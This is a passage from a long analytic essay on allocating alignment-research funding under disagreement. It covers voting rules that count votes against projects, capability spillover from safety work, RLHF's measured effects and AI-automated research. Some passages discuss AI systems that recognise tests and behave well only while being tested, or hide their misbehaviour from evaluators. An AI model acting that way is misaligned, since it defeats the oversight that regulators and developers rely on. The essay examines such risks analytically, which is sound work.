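The funder could also cap the harmful work instead of banning it. If it allows at most 25 units of capability-adjacent research, A's holders will put their other 25 units into the shared project. The programme is then worth 350 by A's standards and 400 by B's. A cap is a reasonable compromise when each unit of research does a similar amount of harm. It does much less good when the harm comes from publishing a single method, since 25 units may be enough to find it.

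The funder could also require a supermajority, so that a disputed project needs the support of views that together have, say, two-thirds of the credence. With only two views, either can veto a project if it has more than a third of the credence. With three, the funder must decide how to count a view that is indifferent. Suppose the funder has 50% credence in View A, 20% in View B and 30% in a third view on which capability-adjacent research is useless but harmless. The research then has the support of 50% of all the credence, which is too little, but 71% if the funder leaves out the indifferent view, which is enough.

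### Ballots with a column for "against"

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, has recently begun to distinguish indifference from opposition. Much of the work is on electing a committee with a fixed number of seats. In the standard version, each voter approves some candidates, and a proportional rule guarantees large enough groups with similar tastes their share of the seats. Leaving a candidate unapproved can mean indifference or dislike. A funder can treat grants as the candidates and its credences as the votes, so that 60% credence in View A becomes 60 voters out of 100.

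In *Proportionality in Committee Selection with Negative Feelings*, Talmon and Page (2021) let voters approve, disapprove or stay neutral, and propose seven definitions of a proportional result. The strictest applies to any group large enough to deserve a seat, if some members approve of a candidate and none disapprove. At least one member must then get a candidate they approve of, and the committee can't include anyone the whole group disapproves of.

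This is sometimes impossible. Suppose two voters both approve of one candidate and disapprove of the other. If those are the only candidates for two seats, the disapproved one gets in because both seats must be filled. A funder could avoid that by leaving money unspent. But some of the weaker definitions, which drop the ban on disapproved candidates, can also be impossible to satisfy. The two definitions that Talmon and Page say a committee can always satisfy don't take disapproval into account.

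Talmon and Page also tested four voting rules on 10,000 randomly generated elections. At least about 97% of the time, the rules satisfied three of the definitions that take account of disapproval. This is weak evidence about two entrenched camps, because random ballots rarely divide voters into two blocs that each oppose what the other wants.

Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes*, obtained stronger results. In their main example, 100 voters fill up to ten seats. Here the candidates can be grants and the voters can be credences:

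| | 60 voters (View A) | 40 voters (View B) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 theoretical projects | neutral | approve |
| 7 capability-adjacent projects | approve | disapprove |
| 10 other projects that A's holders favour | approve | neutral |

Counting only approvals can elect all seven disputed projects and three of the last group, so the 40 voters get every project they oppose and none they want. Subtracting disapprovals from approvals does better, but theoretical work still gets no seats because all ten go to the last group. Kraiczy and her co-authors say this subtraction is the usual method where negative votes exist. The Polish city of Sopot used it in a vote on how to spend part of the public budget.

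How much a minority can block depends on the role a voting rule gives to votes against. In the paper's symmetric model, blocking a project a voter opposes counts as much as electing one the voter supports. If 60 voters want ten projects that the other 40 oppose, and nobody cares about anything else, about six projects go ahead and four don't. The minority's blocking power is proportional to its size, but blocking uses up influence it could have used to elect its own projects.

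Voters can easily waste that influence. In one of the paper's examples, five voters are filling one seat. Three want candidate *b* and oppose candidate *a*, and the other two want candidate *c*. Under Phragmén's rule, voters steadily earn virtual money, and the three soon have enough to buy either *b*'s election or *a*'s exclusion. If they exclude *a*, whom nobody supports, their money is gone and *c* wins. Holders of view B could make the same mistake by using their influence to stop research that holders of view A were never going to fund. Kraiczy and her co-authors looked for a way to cancel such pointless vetoes without cancelling useful ones, but they found that neither Phragmén's rule nor the other rule they tested can always do this perfectly.

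### Taxing opposed projects

The paper's asymmetric model suits a funder better. Voters keep their full claim to the projects they support, whether or not they also block others. Two guarantees apply in this model:

- Positive representation: a group earns seats for the projects its members all approve according to its size minus the number of opponents. With 100 voters and ten seats, 60 supporters facing 40 opponents count as 20, which earns two seats.
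- Group Veto: the same subtraction limits how many disputed projects can win. With 60 supporters and 40 opponents, the limit is two seats.

In the example above, this means at most two capability-adjacent projects can win. If A's holders wanted no other projects, they would get exactly two.

Both guarantees hold under a rule that makes opposed projects more expensive. Each voter gets an equal share of virtual money, and a project's supporters split its price. The price is the number of supporters divided by their lead over opponents, so a project that nobody opposes costs 1 and a project with 60 supporters and 40 opponents costs 3. In the example, A's voters spend their money on six unopposed projects and B's voters buy four theoretical ones. Projects with at least as many opponents as supporters can't win.

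Subtracting points for harm doesn't work as well. Kraiczy and her co-authors prove that a rule can't guarantee positive representation if it scores committees by adding points for approved members and subtracting any for disapproved ones.

These results about committees also apply to a budget that the funder can divide finely, if each unit of money is treated as a separate seat and each unit of a project as a separate candidate. If A's holders have a share *p* of the votes, everyone else opposes capability-adjacent research and there is no shared project, their 100*p* units buy 100(2*p* − 1) units of research. They get none at a credence of 50%, 20 at 60%, 50 at 75% and 80 at 90%. At 75%, the tax takes the other 25 of their units. If the funder spends those 25 on theory, the programme is worth 500 by A's standards and 100 by B's, compared with 750 and −350 under the proportional split.

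When A's holders compensate by funding theory work, the repair rule amounts to a price of 1.8 per unit of research, whatever the credences. The opposition tax sets the same price when the credence in View A is about 69%. It is harsher than the repair rule below that credence and milder above it.

The tax's weakness is that a ballot records whether a project is harmful but not how harmful. B's holders can therefore limit research that would bring dangerous systems a day closer as much as research that would bring them a year closer. Approvals don't record degree either. If both camps approve the shared project in the worked budget, the rule spends all 100 units on it, because everyone shares the cost. It would do the same if A's holders valued the project at 1 per unit instead of 4. With the actual values, this happens to be the max-min answer, the one that does best for whichever view comes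 off worse, and it is worth 400 to each view.

### Rules that count the size of the harm

In *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) deal directly with divisible budgets and the size of the harm. They consider choices in which every option hurts somebody, such as where to put a landfill. They note that economists have a well-developed theory of how to divide chores, but hardly any theory of choices whose burdens fall on everybody at once.

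The difficulty starts with the core, the usual test of fairness. An allocation passes if no group would do better by taking its share of the resources and acting alone. With chores, a group that acts alone has to do all the chores itself, so nobody outside it is affected. But a group that chooses a landfill site may put it beside people outside the group.

One of the paper's replacements lets a group object only by proposing an alternative that limits the harm to outsiders. This can produce very unfair results. Suppose the first of two sites does 1 unit of harm to the first town and none to the second town, while the second site does 0.5 units to the first town and 1 to the second. The only allocation that survives such objections always uses the second site, so the second town gets its worst result every time.

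Under the other replacement, the completion core, a group may object only if it would do better by directing its own share of the decision, even if everyone else used their shares in the way that hurt it most. Each of two equal sides therefore does at least as well as the average of its best and worst possible results. In the worked budget, A's holders must get at least 500 and B's at least 100. An even split already gives them exactly that, so the guarantee protects B's holders very little.

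Stronger guarantees may be impossible when there are more than two views. Suppose there are three, each with its own project, and on each view its own project is harmless and the other two are equally harmful. However the funder splits the budget, some view's project gets at most a third of the money, so on that view the harm is at least two-thirds of the worst it could be.

Cookson and his co-authors offer a rule that always meets the completion core. It chooses the allocation with the largest product of the sides' gains, where each side's gain is how much better the allocation is for it than its worst available allocation. The paper covers only harmful options, but adding a constant to one side's scores changes neither the rule's choice nor the guarantee, so a funder can also use the rule for a mix of good and harmful projects.

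This is the Nash solution with the anti-utopia starting point, so in the worked budget the programme is again worth 500 by A's standards and 200 by B's. It also has the same flaw, since an application for a harmful project that nobody wants can change the result. Cookson and colleagues prove that some flaw of this sort is unavoidable, because no rule can guarantee everyone a fair share, treat the simplest symmetrical cases equally, and also ignore options that it wouldn't have chosen. A funder that uses the rule can reduce the problem by first screening out applications that no view supports.

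## Arguments that alignment research can do harm

Most of these rules need an estimate of how harmful a project is. In the worked budget, B's holders put the harm of capability-adjacent research at 8 per unit, which they need to justify. The research may use up time, lead companies to release systems they would otherwise have kept back, reassure people who ought to worry, or train staff who go on to do capabilities work. A's holders dispute all of these claims and think some of B's favoured work does harm too.

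### Staying ahead of capabilities

Many alignment researchers accept that their work speeds up AI development a little. They often defend the work on the principle of differential technological development, which holds that when nobody can prevent a dangerous technology, people should try to bring forward the technologies that protect against it. On this principle, a project that advances both safety and capabilities is worth doing if it advances safety more.

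*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that safety research should improve safety by more than ordinary progress would have done anyway. A researcher can raise a model's safety score simply by making the model more capable in general, and the paper calls these gains in general capability "capabilities externalities". It recommends that researchers report them alongside their safety results and, as a precaution, avoid them.

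Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about alignment, thinks that most research defended as helping alignment more than capabilities does more harm than good. He objects to this defence because it adds together two kinds of alignment work that can't replace each other.

### Work that takes consecutive years

Soares's argument uses a deliberately simple model. Suppose that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into 5-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, it might take 1,800 people ten years, if only a tenth of them do the job properly and only half of the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each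 take 25 consecutive years. Four people could work on these at the same time, but adding people wouldn't finish any of them sooner.

Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, and a project would complete all 900 person-years of divisible work but bring AGI two years closer.

| | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| Years until AGI | 26 | 24 |
| Divisible work still to do | 900 person-years | none |
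| Years the consecutive work needs | 25 | 25 |
| Consecutive work | finished with a year to spare | a year short |

The project completes 90% of the alignment work and uses less than 8% of the time, so it easily passes the test of advancing safety more than capabilities, but it is still fatal.

Money can make up for lost time on the divisible work, but not on the consecutive work. In 26 years one researcher can finish five of the 5-year pieces, so 36 people could do all 180. In 24 years each can finish only four, so the same work takes 45 people. A funder that lost two years could make up for it on the divisible work by hiring nine more researchers.

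Soares thinks that observing how current systems behave can mostly be divided among thousands of people working at once. He thinks theoretical work on how minds pursue goals mostly has to be done in sequence, because it depends on somebody finding the right concepts. His examples of sequential work include general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He also thinks a field sometimes has to train a generation in a half-right framework before anyone can move beyond it.

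The model is harsher than it needs to be because it assumes a fixed deadline. Suppose instead that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 20 and 40 years from now. The chance of getting the full 25 years is then 75%, and bringing AGI forward by two years cuts it to 65%. If success requires both kinds of work, and the chances of finishing each are independent, the project must raise the chance of finishing the divisible work by about 15% of its current value to break even. Raising it from 50% to 60% is enough, because the chance of overall success rises from 37.5% to 39%, but raising it from 90% to 100% lowers the chance of overall success from 67.5% to 65%.

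A project that uses up one month instead of two years lowers the 75% by only about 0.4 percentage points. Even someone who accepts Soares's model could support such a project for a small gain in divisible work. His conclusion therefore depends on both how much time alignment research uses up and how much of the work is consecutive.

View A's holders reject the premise that much of the necessary work must be done in sequence and can be done in advance. They think researchers make slow progress on advanced systems because they don't yet have those systems to test. If useful work can't start until the systems exist, losing two of the years before then does little harm. Soares imagines a capabilities researcher arguing similarly that alignment will be easier once there is an artificial mind to study, and that money and talent will pour in as the danger becomes obvious. Soares doubts that more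 than a handful of years would be left by then. Even if the talent did arrive, he says, it would add person-years without adding consecutive years.

Historical examples can't settle how much alignment research has to be done in sequence. Physics and mathematics have examples of slow conceptual work, but engineers have often built things that worked before anyone had a good theory of them.

Soares objects to some alignment research, but he expects that if the future goes well, major progress in alignment will be the main reason. He admits that the theoretical work he favours could produce advances in capabilities. He thinks theorists are less likely to publish such advances and other researchers are less likely to notice them, but he concedes that an unusual idea would save more time than a mainstream one if it worked. The worked budget leaves out this risk because it treats theoretical research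 as harmless by everyone's standards.

### Making risky systems good enough to release

A company has little reason to sell a cleaning robot that occasionally kills someone. Safety research that removes the obvious failures makes the robot worth selling, though the robot may still have a rarer and worse fault. Companies also tend to accept more risk than the public would, because most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

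Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if its maker releases it, and the maker will accept no more than 5%. Researchers reduce the risk to 4%, and the maker releases the system. The research has raised the risk from roughly zero to 4% if the maker would otherwise have held the system back, but cut it from 10% to 4% if the maker would have given in to competition and released it anyway. On average, the research does harm if the chance of release without it was below 40%. People who hold view A tend to think competition makes this chance high.

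*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) discusses a "dangerous valley" problem of this kind. Its proposed remedies include licences that would let regulators block particular releases, and tight security to stop reckless people from stealing models. People who hold view B want to fund most of this work, so a funder might make alignment research safer by funding these measures alongside it.

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make a more general version of this argument in *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* They describe a climber who is certain to fall eventually. Without chalk on her hands, she falls early and breaks a few bones. With chalk, she climbs higher first and the fall may kill her, so giving her chalk is irresponsible. They argue that AI safety measures likewise make the eventual failure worse if three things are true: AI systems will inevitably fail, more powerful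 systems do more damage when they fail, and safety measures let systems become more powerful before failing.

The first assumption is the weakest. If failure isn't certain, a funder has to compare the extra damage with the lower chance of failure. For example, if safety work lets a system grow until its failure would do ten times as much damage, the work must cut the chance of failure by more than nine-tenths to reduce the expected damage. People who hold view A would add that developers can learn from a small failure.

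The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how much AI labs might offset safety gains by going faster. In the model, three labs race as AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to outdoing human scientists in every field. At first they spend half of their computing power on capabilities research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs didn't change speed, the chance would fall to 63%. But the labs respond by raising capabilities research to 61% of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across several such improvements, the labs' response cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

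The research still helps in Gan's model, but less than it would if the labs kept the same speed. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures are illustrations of the effect, not measurements. The model also assumes that the labs know how dangerous their systems are, so it leaves out the possibility that safety work misleads them about the danger.

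### False reassurance and lost recruits

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a new system is dangerous, and that a test would catch 90% of dangerous systems. If the system passes, the regulator should lower its estimate to about 9%. But if a dangerous system can recognise the test and behave well, as View B's holders fear, the estimate should stay at 50%, and the regulator would have been better off without the test. View A's holders can reply that without tests the regulator would have to trust the company, which is worse. Researchers could also reduce the harm by saying whether they expect a method to keep working as systems become more capable, as *Safeguarding the Safeguards* recommends.

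Research can also affect policy by making alignment look easier or harder than it is. Karnofsky, quoted in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, said that how tractable alignment research looks will influence policy, and that most work touching policy has a high chance of doing harm. This concern might apply to either camp's work.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, once listed ways his own research might have done harm. He might crowd out people who would do better work, persuade people of things that aren't true, or make people worry less about alignment. His work might also shield irresponsible projects from criticism (a common complaint about partnerships with the labs), or hasten dangerous systems whose makers needed his techniques to build or sell them.

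Safety research training programmes teach skills that the labs also want for capabilities work. To take invented figures, if 10,000 people worked on capabilities and 300 on alignment, one person who switched from alignment to capabilities would add 0.01% to the larger group, which would bring progress forward by about nine hours over ten years. The switch would also remove 0.33% of the alignment workforce, which seems a more serious loss. Christiano has used the same comparison to defend his own work, saying that even if he pushed AI forward full-time, he would be a small part of that effort, while he was a much larger part of alignment research.

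If people concerned about safety are right about where AI is heading and most of the field is wrong, their ideas could speed up capabilities by more than one would expect from their numbers.

### Reasons to expect waste

Christiano has also defended the assumption that money spent on a mistaken view is at worst wasted, although he was talking about his own research. He said that once people are making a serious effort to do good, their work is much more likely to make no difference than to do harm. He doubts that people often change the world a lot by accident, because doing so usually takes deliberate effort. He thinks those who worry about side effects often make large numerical mistakes. He accepted that perhaps half of all well-meant actions make the world worse in hindsight, but mostly through random consequences that nobody could have predicted.

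If he is right, the −8 in the worked budget should be much closer to zero. If it were −0.5, capability-adjacent research would do good on average at any credence in View A above about 5%, rather than above 44%.

Christiano allowed that the harm might matter if alignment research wasn't helping much, but said the lack of benefit would then be a better reason to stop. That is a good answer for someone who would stop, but a funder with separate budgets would continue, because it has promised a share to people who hold view A in case they are right. If they are wrong, the research goes on with no benefit to outweigh even a small harm.

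People who hold A also say that much of the harm would happen without them, because others would soon find the same methods. Suppose a method makes all AI progress 10% faster. If nobody else would ever have found it, a system that was ten years away arrives about 11 months sooner. If another lab would have found it six months later, the system arrives only about two and a half weeks sooner. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's defence of his work on human feedback, made a similar point about that method. People still dispute its effect on the industry.

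This argument reduces the expected benefit as well as the harm. If another lab would have found the method six months later, the funder gets only six months of safer models. The research therefore has less effect, but whether that effect is good or bad overall probably doesn't change. A funder that relies on this argument still has to explain why the research is worth paying for. TW123, an EA Forum user, suggested that altruists should support only research that has a chance of reducing the risk, after accounting for any lost time, and that the market, governments and the desire for status don't already reward enough. Alignment methods that make products more useful will often fail the second condition.

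The most positive reply is that weak systems can fail without killing anyone, and that people who have corrected a fault in one have tools and experience when a similar fault appears in a stronger system. There is some evidence that fixes carry over. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports training methods that reduced ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test not used to develop them and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

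View B's holders wouldn't find this very reassuring, because they worry about systems that differ from today's in kind, such as those that can recognise a test. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even Anthropic's best practice is far from adequate for what is coming.

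### Harm that View A sees in View B's work

Christiano made exceptions to his presumption of harmlessness for attempts to gain political influence and work meant to undermine other people's plans. A campaign to slow the labs fits both exceptions. Someone who accepts his reasoning might therefore assign a small negative value to alignment research by B's standards and a larger negative value to the campaign by A's.

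A slowdown leaves people living with existing systems for longer, and those systems may be dangerous. In Gan's model, a month of safety research cuts all later danger by about 8%. A month's pause in capabilities research therefore lowers the total risk only if the danger still ahead exceeds about 12 times the danger of one more month with current systems. At the start of the scenario the ratio is several hundred to one, so a pause helps a great deal. Near the end, when the systems are powerful and little danger lies ahead, the same pause adds risk. If safety research made no progress during a pause because it needed newer models to study, every month of waiting would add risk, which is close to what A's holders believe.

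A slowdown may also gain less time than its supporters expect. In Gan's model, a lab that halves its capabilities research takes 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is short because the lab has more computing power by the time it reaches each later stage.

People who hold view A worry most about slowing only the labs that care about safety. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs almost stops capabilities research, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on it from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the gain from a rule that binds all three. But the model assumes that all three labs are equally careful. If the one that slowed down were the most careful, its loss of influence might cancel the benefit. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which asked people to choose between safe and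 unsafe development in a simulated race, suggests that a lab that loses its lead may become less careful.

A law binding everyone would avoid some of these problems but could create others. In November 2026 Amodei called on Congress to set a speed limit on AI that helps to build its successors. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), on Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts news and commentary, reports an objection by Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He said that the plan did nothing to ensure that officials would use the limit well, and that it would let the leading companies write the rules for their competitors.

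Withholding research results can also be good on one view and harmful on the other. People who hold B often want researchers to keep quiet about findings that could speed up AI, and Soares recommends caution even for theorists. People who hold A would say that secrecy keeps safety methods from people who need them and hides evidence that regulators need. Late in 2026 METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster.

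Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said the information was commercially sensitive, so the decision wasn't purely about safety. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the report, said the debate urgently needed much more and better concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

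In Gan's model, withholding capabilities findings could speed up the race. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added. The labs would then slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan warns that real publication falls well short of this because it is late and incomplete and reaches foreign rivals.

### When AI systems do part of the research

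The models of alignment work so far assume that people do the work. In September 2026, two leading labs disclosed that AI increasingly builds the next version of itself (Barrett 2026, *AI is now building its own successor*). By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have a model that can advance both deep learning and alignment.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the rise in benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and found no clear bottleneck that would stop the trend, though people were still in control of the research. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's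 use of its own AI. Outsiders can't check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

If progress toward AGI doubled in speed, Soares's 26 years would become 13, and the work that needs 25 consecutive years would be out of reach whatever the funder did. In his model, losing more time would then do no harm, because that work would already have failed. His objection is strongest when the time left is close to the time needed. Holders of view B who think AGI is very near should therefore mind capability spillover less than they used to, and want a slowdown much more.

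Some people think dangerous AI is very near. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mother Jones quotes Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months, but says such short estimates are unusual even among people worried about AI. On that timescale, theoretical research that takes decades would be worth little even by View B's standards.

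Automation also makes divisible work cheap. Chen and his co-authors tested methods devised by AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent worked on one fault at a time, searching the literature, proposing a method and training a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve the results. If agents can do much of Soares's 900 person-years, a grant for that kind of work adds less than it used to, and any spillover from it would probably have happened anyway.

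The effect on the consecutive work is much less clear. If a piece of work takes 25 years because it needs 25 years of thinking, an AI system that thinks ten times as fast could finish it in two and a half. The most valuable time for alignment research would then come after such systems exist, as A's holders have always said. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says that automating alignment research is increasingly important for safety research to keep pace.

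But the agents succeeded on faults that existing benchmarks could measure. Chen and colleagues contrast these with harder problems, such as supervising systems that people can't easily check, where an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly argues that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially if systems try to hide their misbehaviour. People who hold B would also object that this plan requires trusting a powerful system before people have worked out how to align it.

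Faster progress also leaves less time to use each generation of AI for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace systems twice as quickly, researchers can use each one for half as long. Human institutions may not speed up at all. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

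Automation also gives alignment research a new way to speed up AI. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that no technical advance is safe in itself, and gives the example of an obedient AI system, which can help its user build an unsafe one. This matters more as AI does more of the research.

A rough calculation suggests how much one alignment method might speed up AI progress. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds about 0.7 of the old rate. If an alignment method made the models 5% more useful as researchers, and that translated directly into speed, progress would be about 2% faster, which would save the company about a week a year. This is much less than the two years in Soares's example, but the savings from several such methods would add up, and each method would also help to produce the next model.

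Anthropic has a rule meant to separate the two kinds of work. According to Freedom Bunker, after the company trains a model more capable than existing ones, it waits 14 days before letting that model help develop later ones, but it exempts safety work from the wait. People who hold view B would worry that the exempt work could also make the next model a better researcher. The rule therefore works only if someone can tell how much a safety project improves a model's research ability. That may be getting harder, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming more difficult to measure.

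## Measured capability gains from alignment research

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented case of alignment research improving capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of its effects in 2022. The models they tested are now several generations old, but the experiments compared models before and after RLHF, which is the comparison a funder needs.

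### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This teaches it a great deal, but not to do what a user asks. When researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it listed other story ideas.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe OpenAI's remedy, which has three steps:

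1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The model from the first step answered thousands of new requests, the reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusted the first model so that it earned higher scores.

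The reward model gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, and predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. These predictions can only be as good as the rankings, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The third step therefore penalizes the model for moving too far from the starting model, which limits how much it can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

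### What the 2022 experiments found

Raters preferred answers from a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

Simpler methods would have closed some of that gap. GPT-3 gave better answers when its prompt included a few good examples, and even better answers after only the first stage of RLHF training. But raters preferred the fully trained model's answers to either alternative's more than 70% of the time.

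RLHF cost much less than training GPT-3, and its final stage used less than 2% as much computing. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing in the alignment of existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers sent.

RLHF at first made OpenAI's models worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning step. The adjusted model beat GPT-3 on a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, but still lagged behind it on reading comprehension and translation.

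The safety gains were also uneven. When an answer was supposed to rely only on text the user had supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When researchers asked for respectful text, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3, but when they asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. OpenAI had put helpfulness first in training, so InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too.

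Anthropic trained its models to refuse harmful requests as well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared models of different sizes on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. RLHF made the small models worse. It improved the average score of the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, when the prompt contained only the question, but made little difference when the prompt also included worked examples.

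That difference suggests that RLHF mostly made it easier to draw out abilities the large models already had. The coding results are consistent with this. Anthropic used RLHF with almost no code in it on models already trained on code. The larger models then solved more programming problems, but Bai and colleagues called the gains modest and found that giving the original model a good prompt worked slightly better. RLHF also didn't help when the prompt contained faulty code. However, people had given their feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have favoured models of that size.

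Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted in Anthropic's training. A reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which answers people would find harmless, and the reverse was also true. Models trained only to be helpful were much easier to provoke into harmful answers. A funder who holds View B could therefore object to paying for the helpfulness data but accept the harmlessness data, although both are part of RLHF.

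The 2022 experiments found a large gain in usefulness and a small, mixed effect on the models' underlying abilities. They could not measure whether the work affected when more powerful systems would arrive, which matters most to holders of View B.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF. Critics of RLHF say it turned an unreliable text generator into a product that started a commercial race. One of them wrote that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a chatbot Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it posted abuse, AI would still be getting minor mentions on the inside pages of newspapers. The same critic compared practical alignment work to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

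In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), Christiano, also an author of InstructGPT, stood by his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. But he didn't think all RLHF research was automatically good, and he rejected the assumption that progress in RLHF is progress in alignment.

The discussion that followed was largely about what would have happened without the safety researchers. In the comments, one of RLHF's developers thought someone else would probably have developed it. He credited ChatGPT to a team led by John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, and believed Schulman would have done this or something equally good anyway. If companies had not adopted RLHF, he thought the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

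Critics replied that doing things sooner matters a great deal. The defence that somebody else would have done the work anyway would also excuse anyone who helped make language models larger.

The developer thought a stronger criticism was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on things that suited smaller models. He had hoped that RLHF would lead to methods for supervising more capable systems, such as debate, but most of that work did poorly on GPT-3 and seemed to succeed only with later models. He had underestimated the model size it needed by about two orders of magnitude. If this criticism is right, the early work did less good than its supporters expected, and a holder of View B has less benefit to set against any harm.

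A participant in the same discussion thought it wasn't crazy to attribute $10 billion of AI investment to ChatGPT, and guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion. On those figures, ChatGPT raised investment by roughly 2% to 5%. If AI progress sped up in proportion for one year, the harm was one to two and a half weeks of extra progress.

Several assumptions could change that estimate:

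- How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Another comment blamed the failure of earlier chatbots mainly on much weaker underlying models. The InstructGPT results are some evidence against this, since raters preferred a small model with RLHF to a much larger one without it, but those raters were paid contractors and not the public choosing a product.
- How soon cruder methods or other teams would have produced something similar.
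- How long the extra investment lasted. If it continued for five years, the same sum gives five to 13 weeks. A critic also pointed out that the race led chip makers to expand production, which makes later models cheaper to train.
- How quickly the returns to extra money fell. Doubling investment in AI probably doesn't double the speed of progress, so the true figure could be much lower.

The experiments show only that RLHF made a given model's answers much more attractive to the people rating them. The claim that RLHF sped up AI rests on guesses about what investors, competitors and chip makers would have done in 2022 without it.

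### Safety tests that measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared many models to see whether a model's scores on safety tests mostly depend on how capable it is. Their co-authors included Hendrycks and Mazeika, who in 2022 had urged safety researchers to report the capability gains from their work. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

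To get a single capability score, the researchers gave 26 chat models 12 tests, including general knowledge, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the results on the same scale, then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Each model's capability score was its result on that combination.

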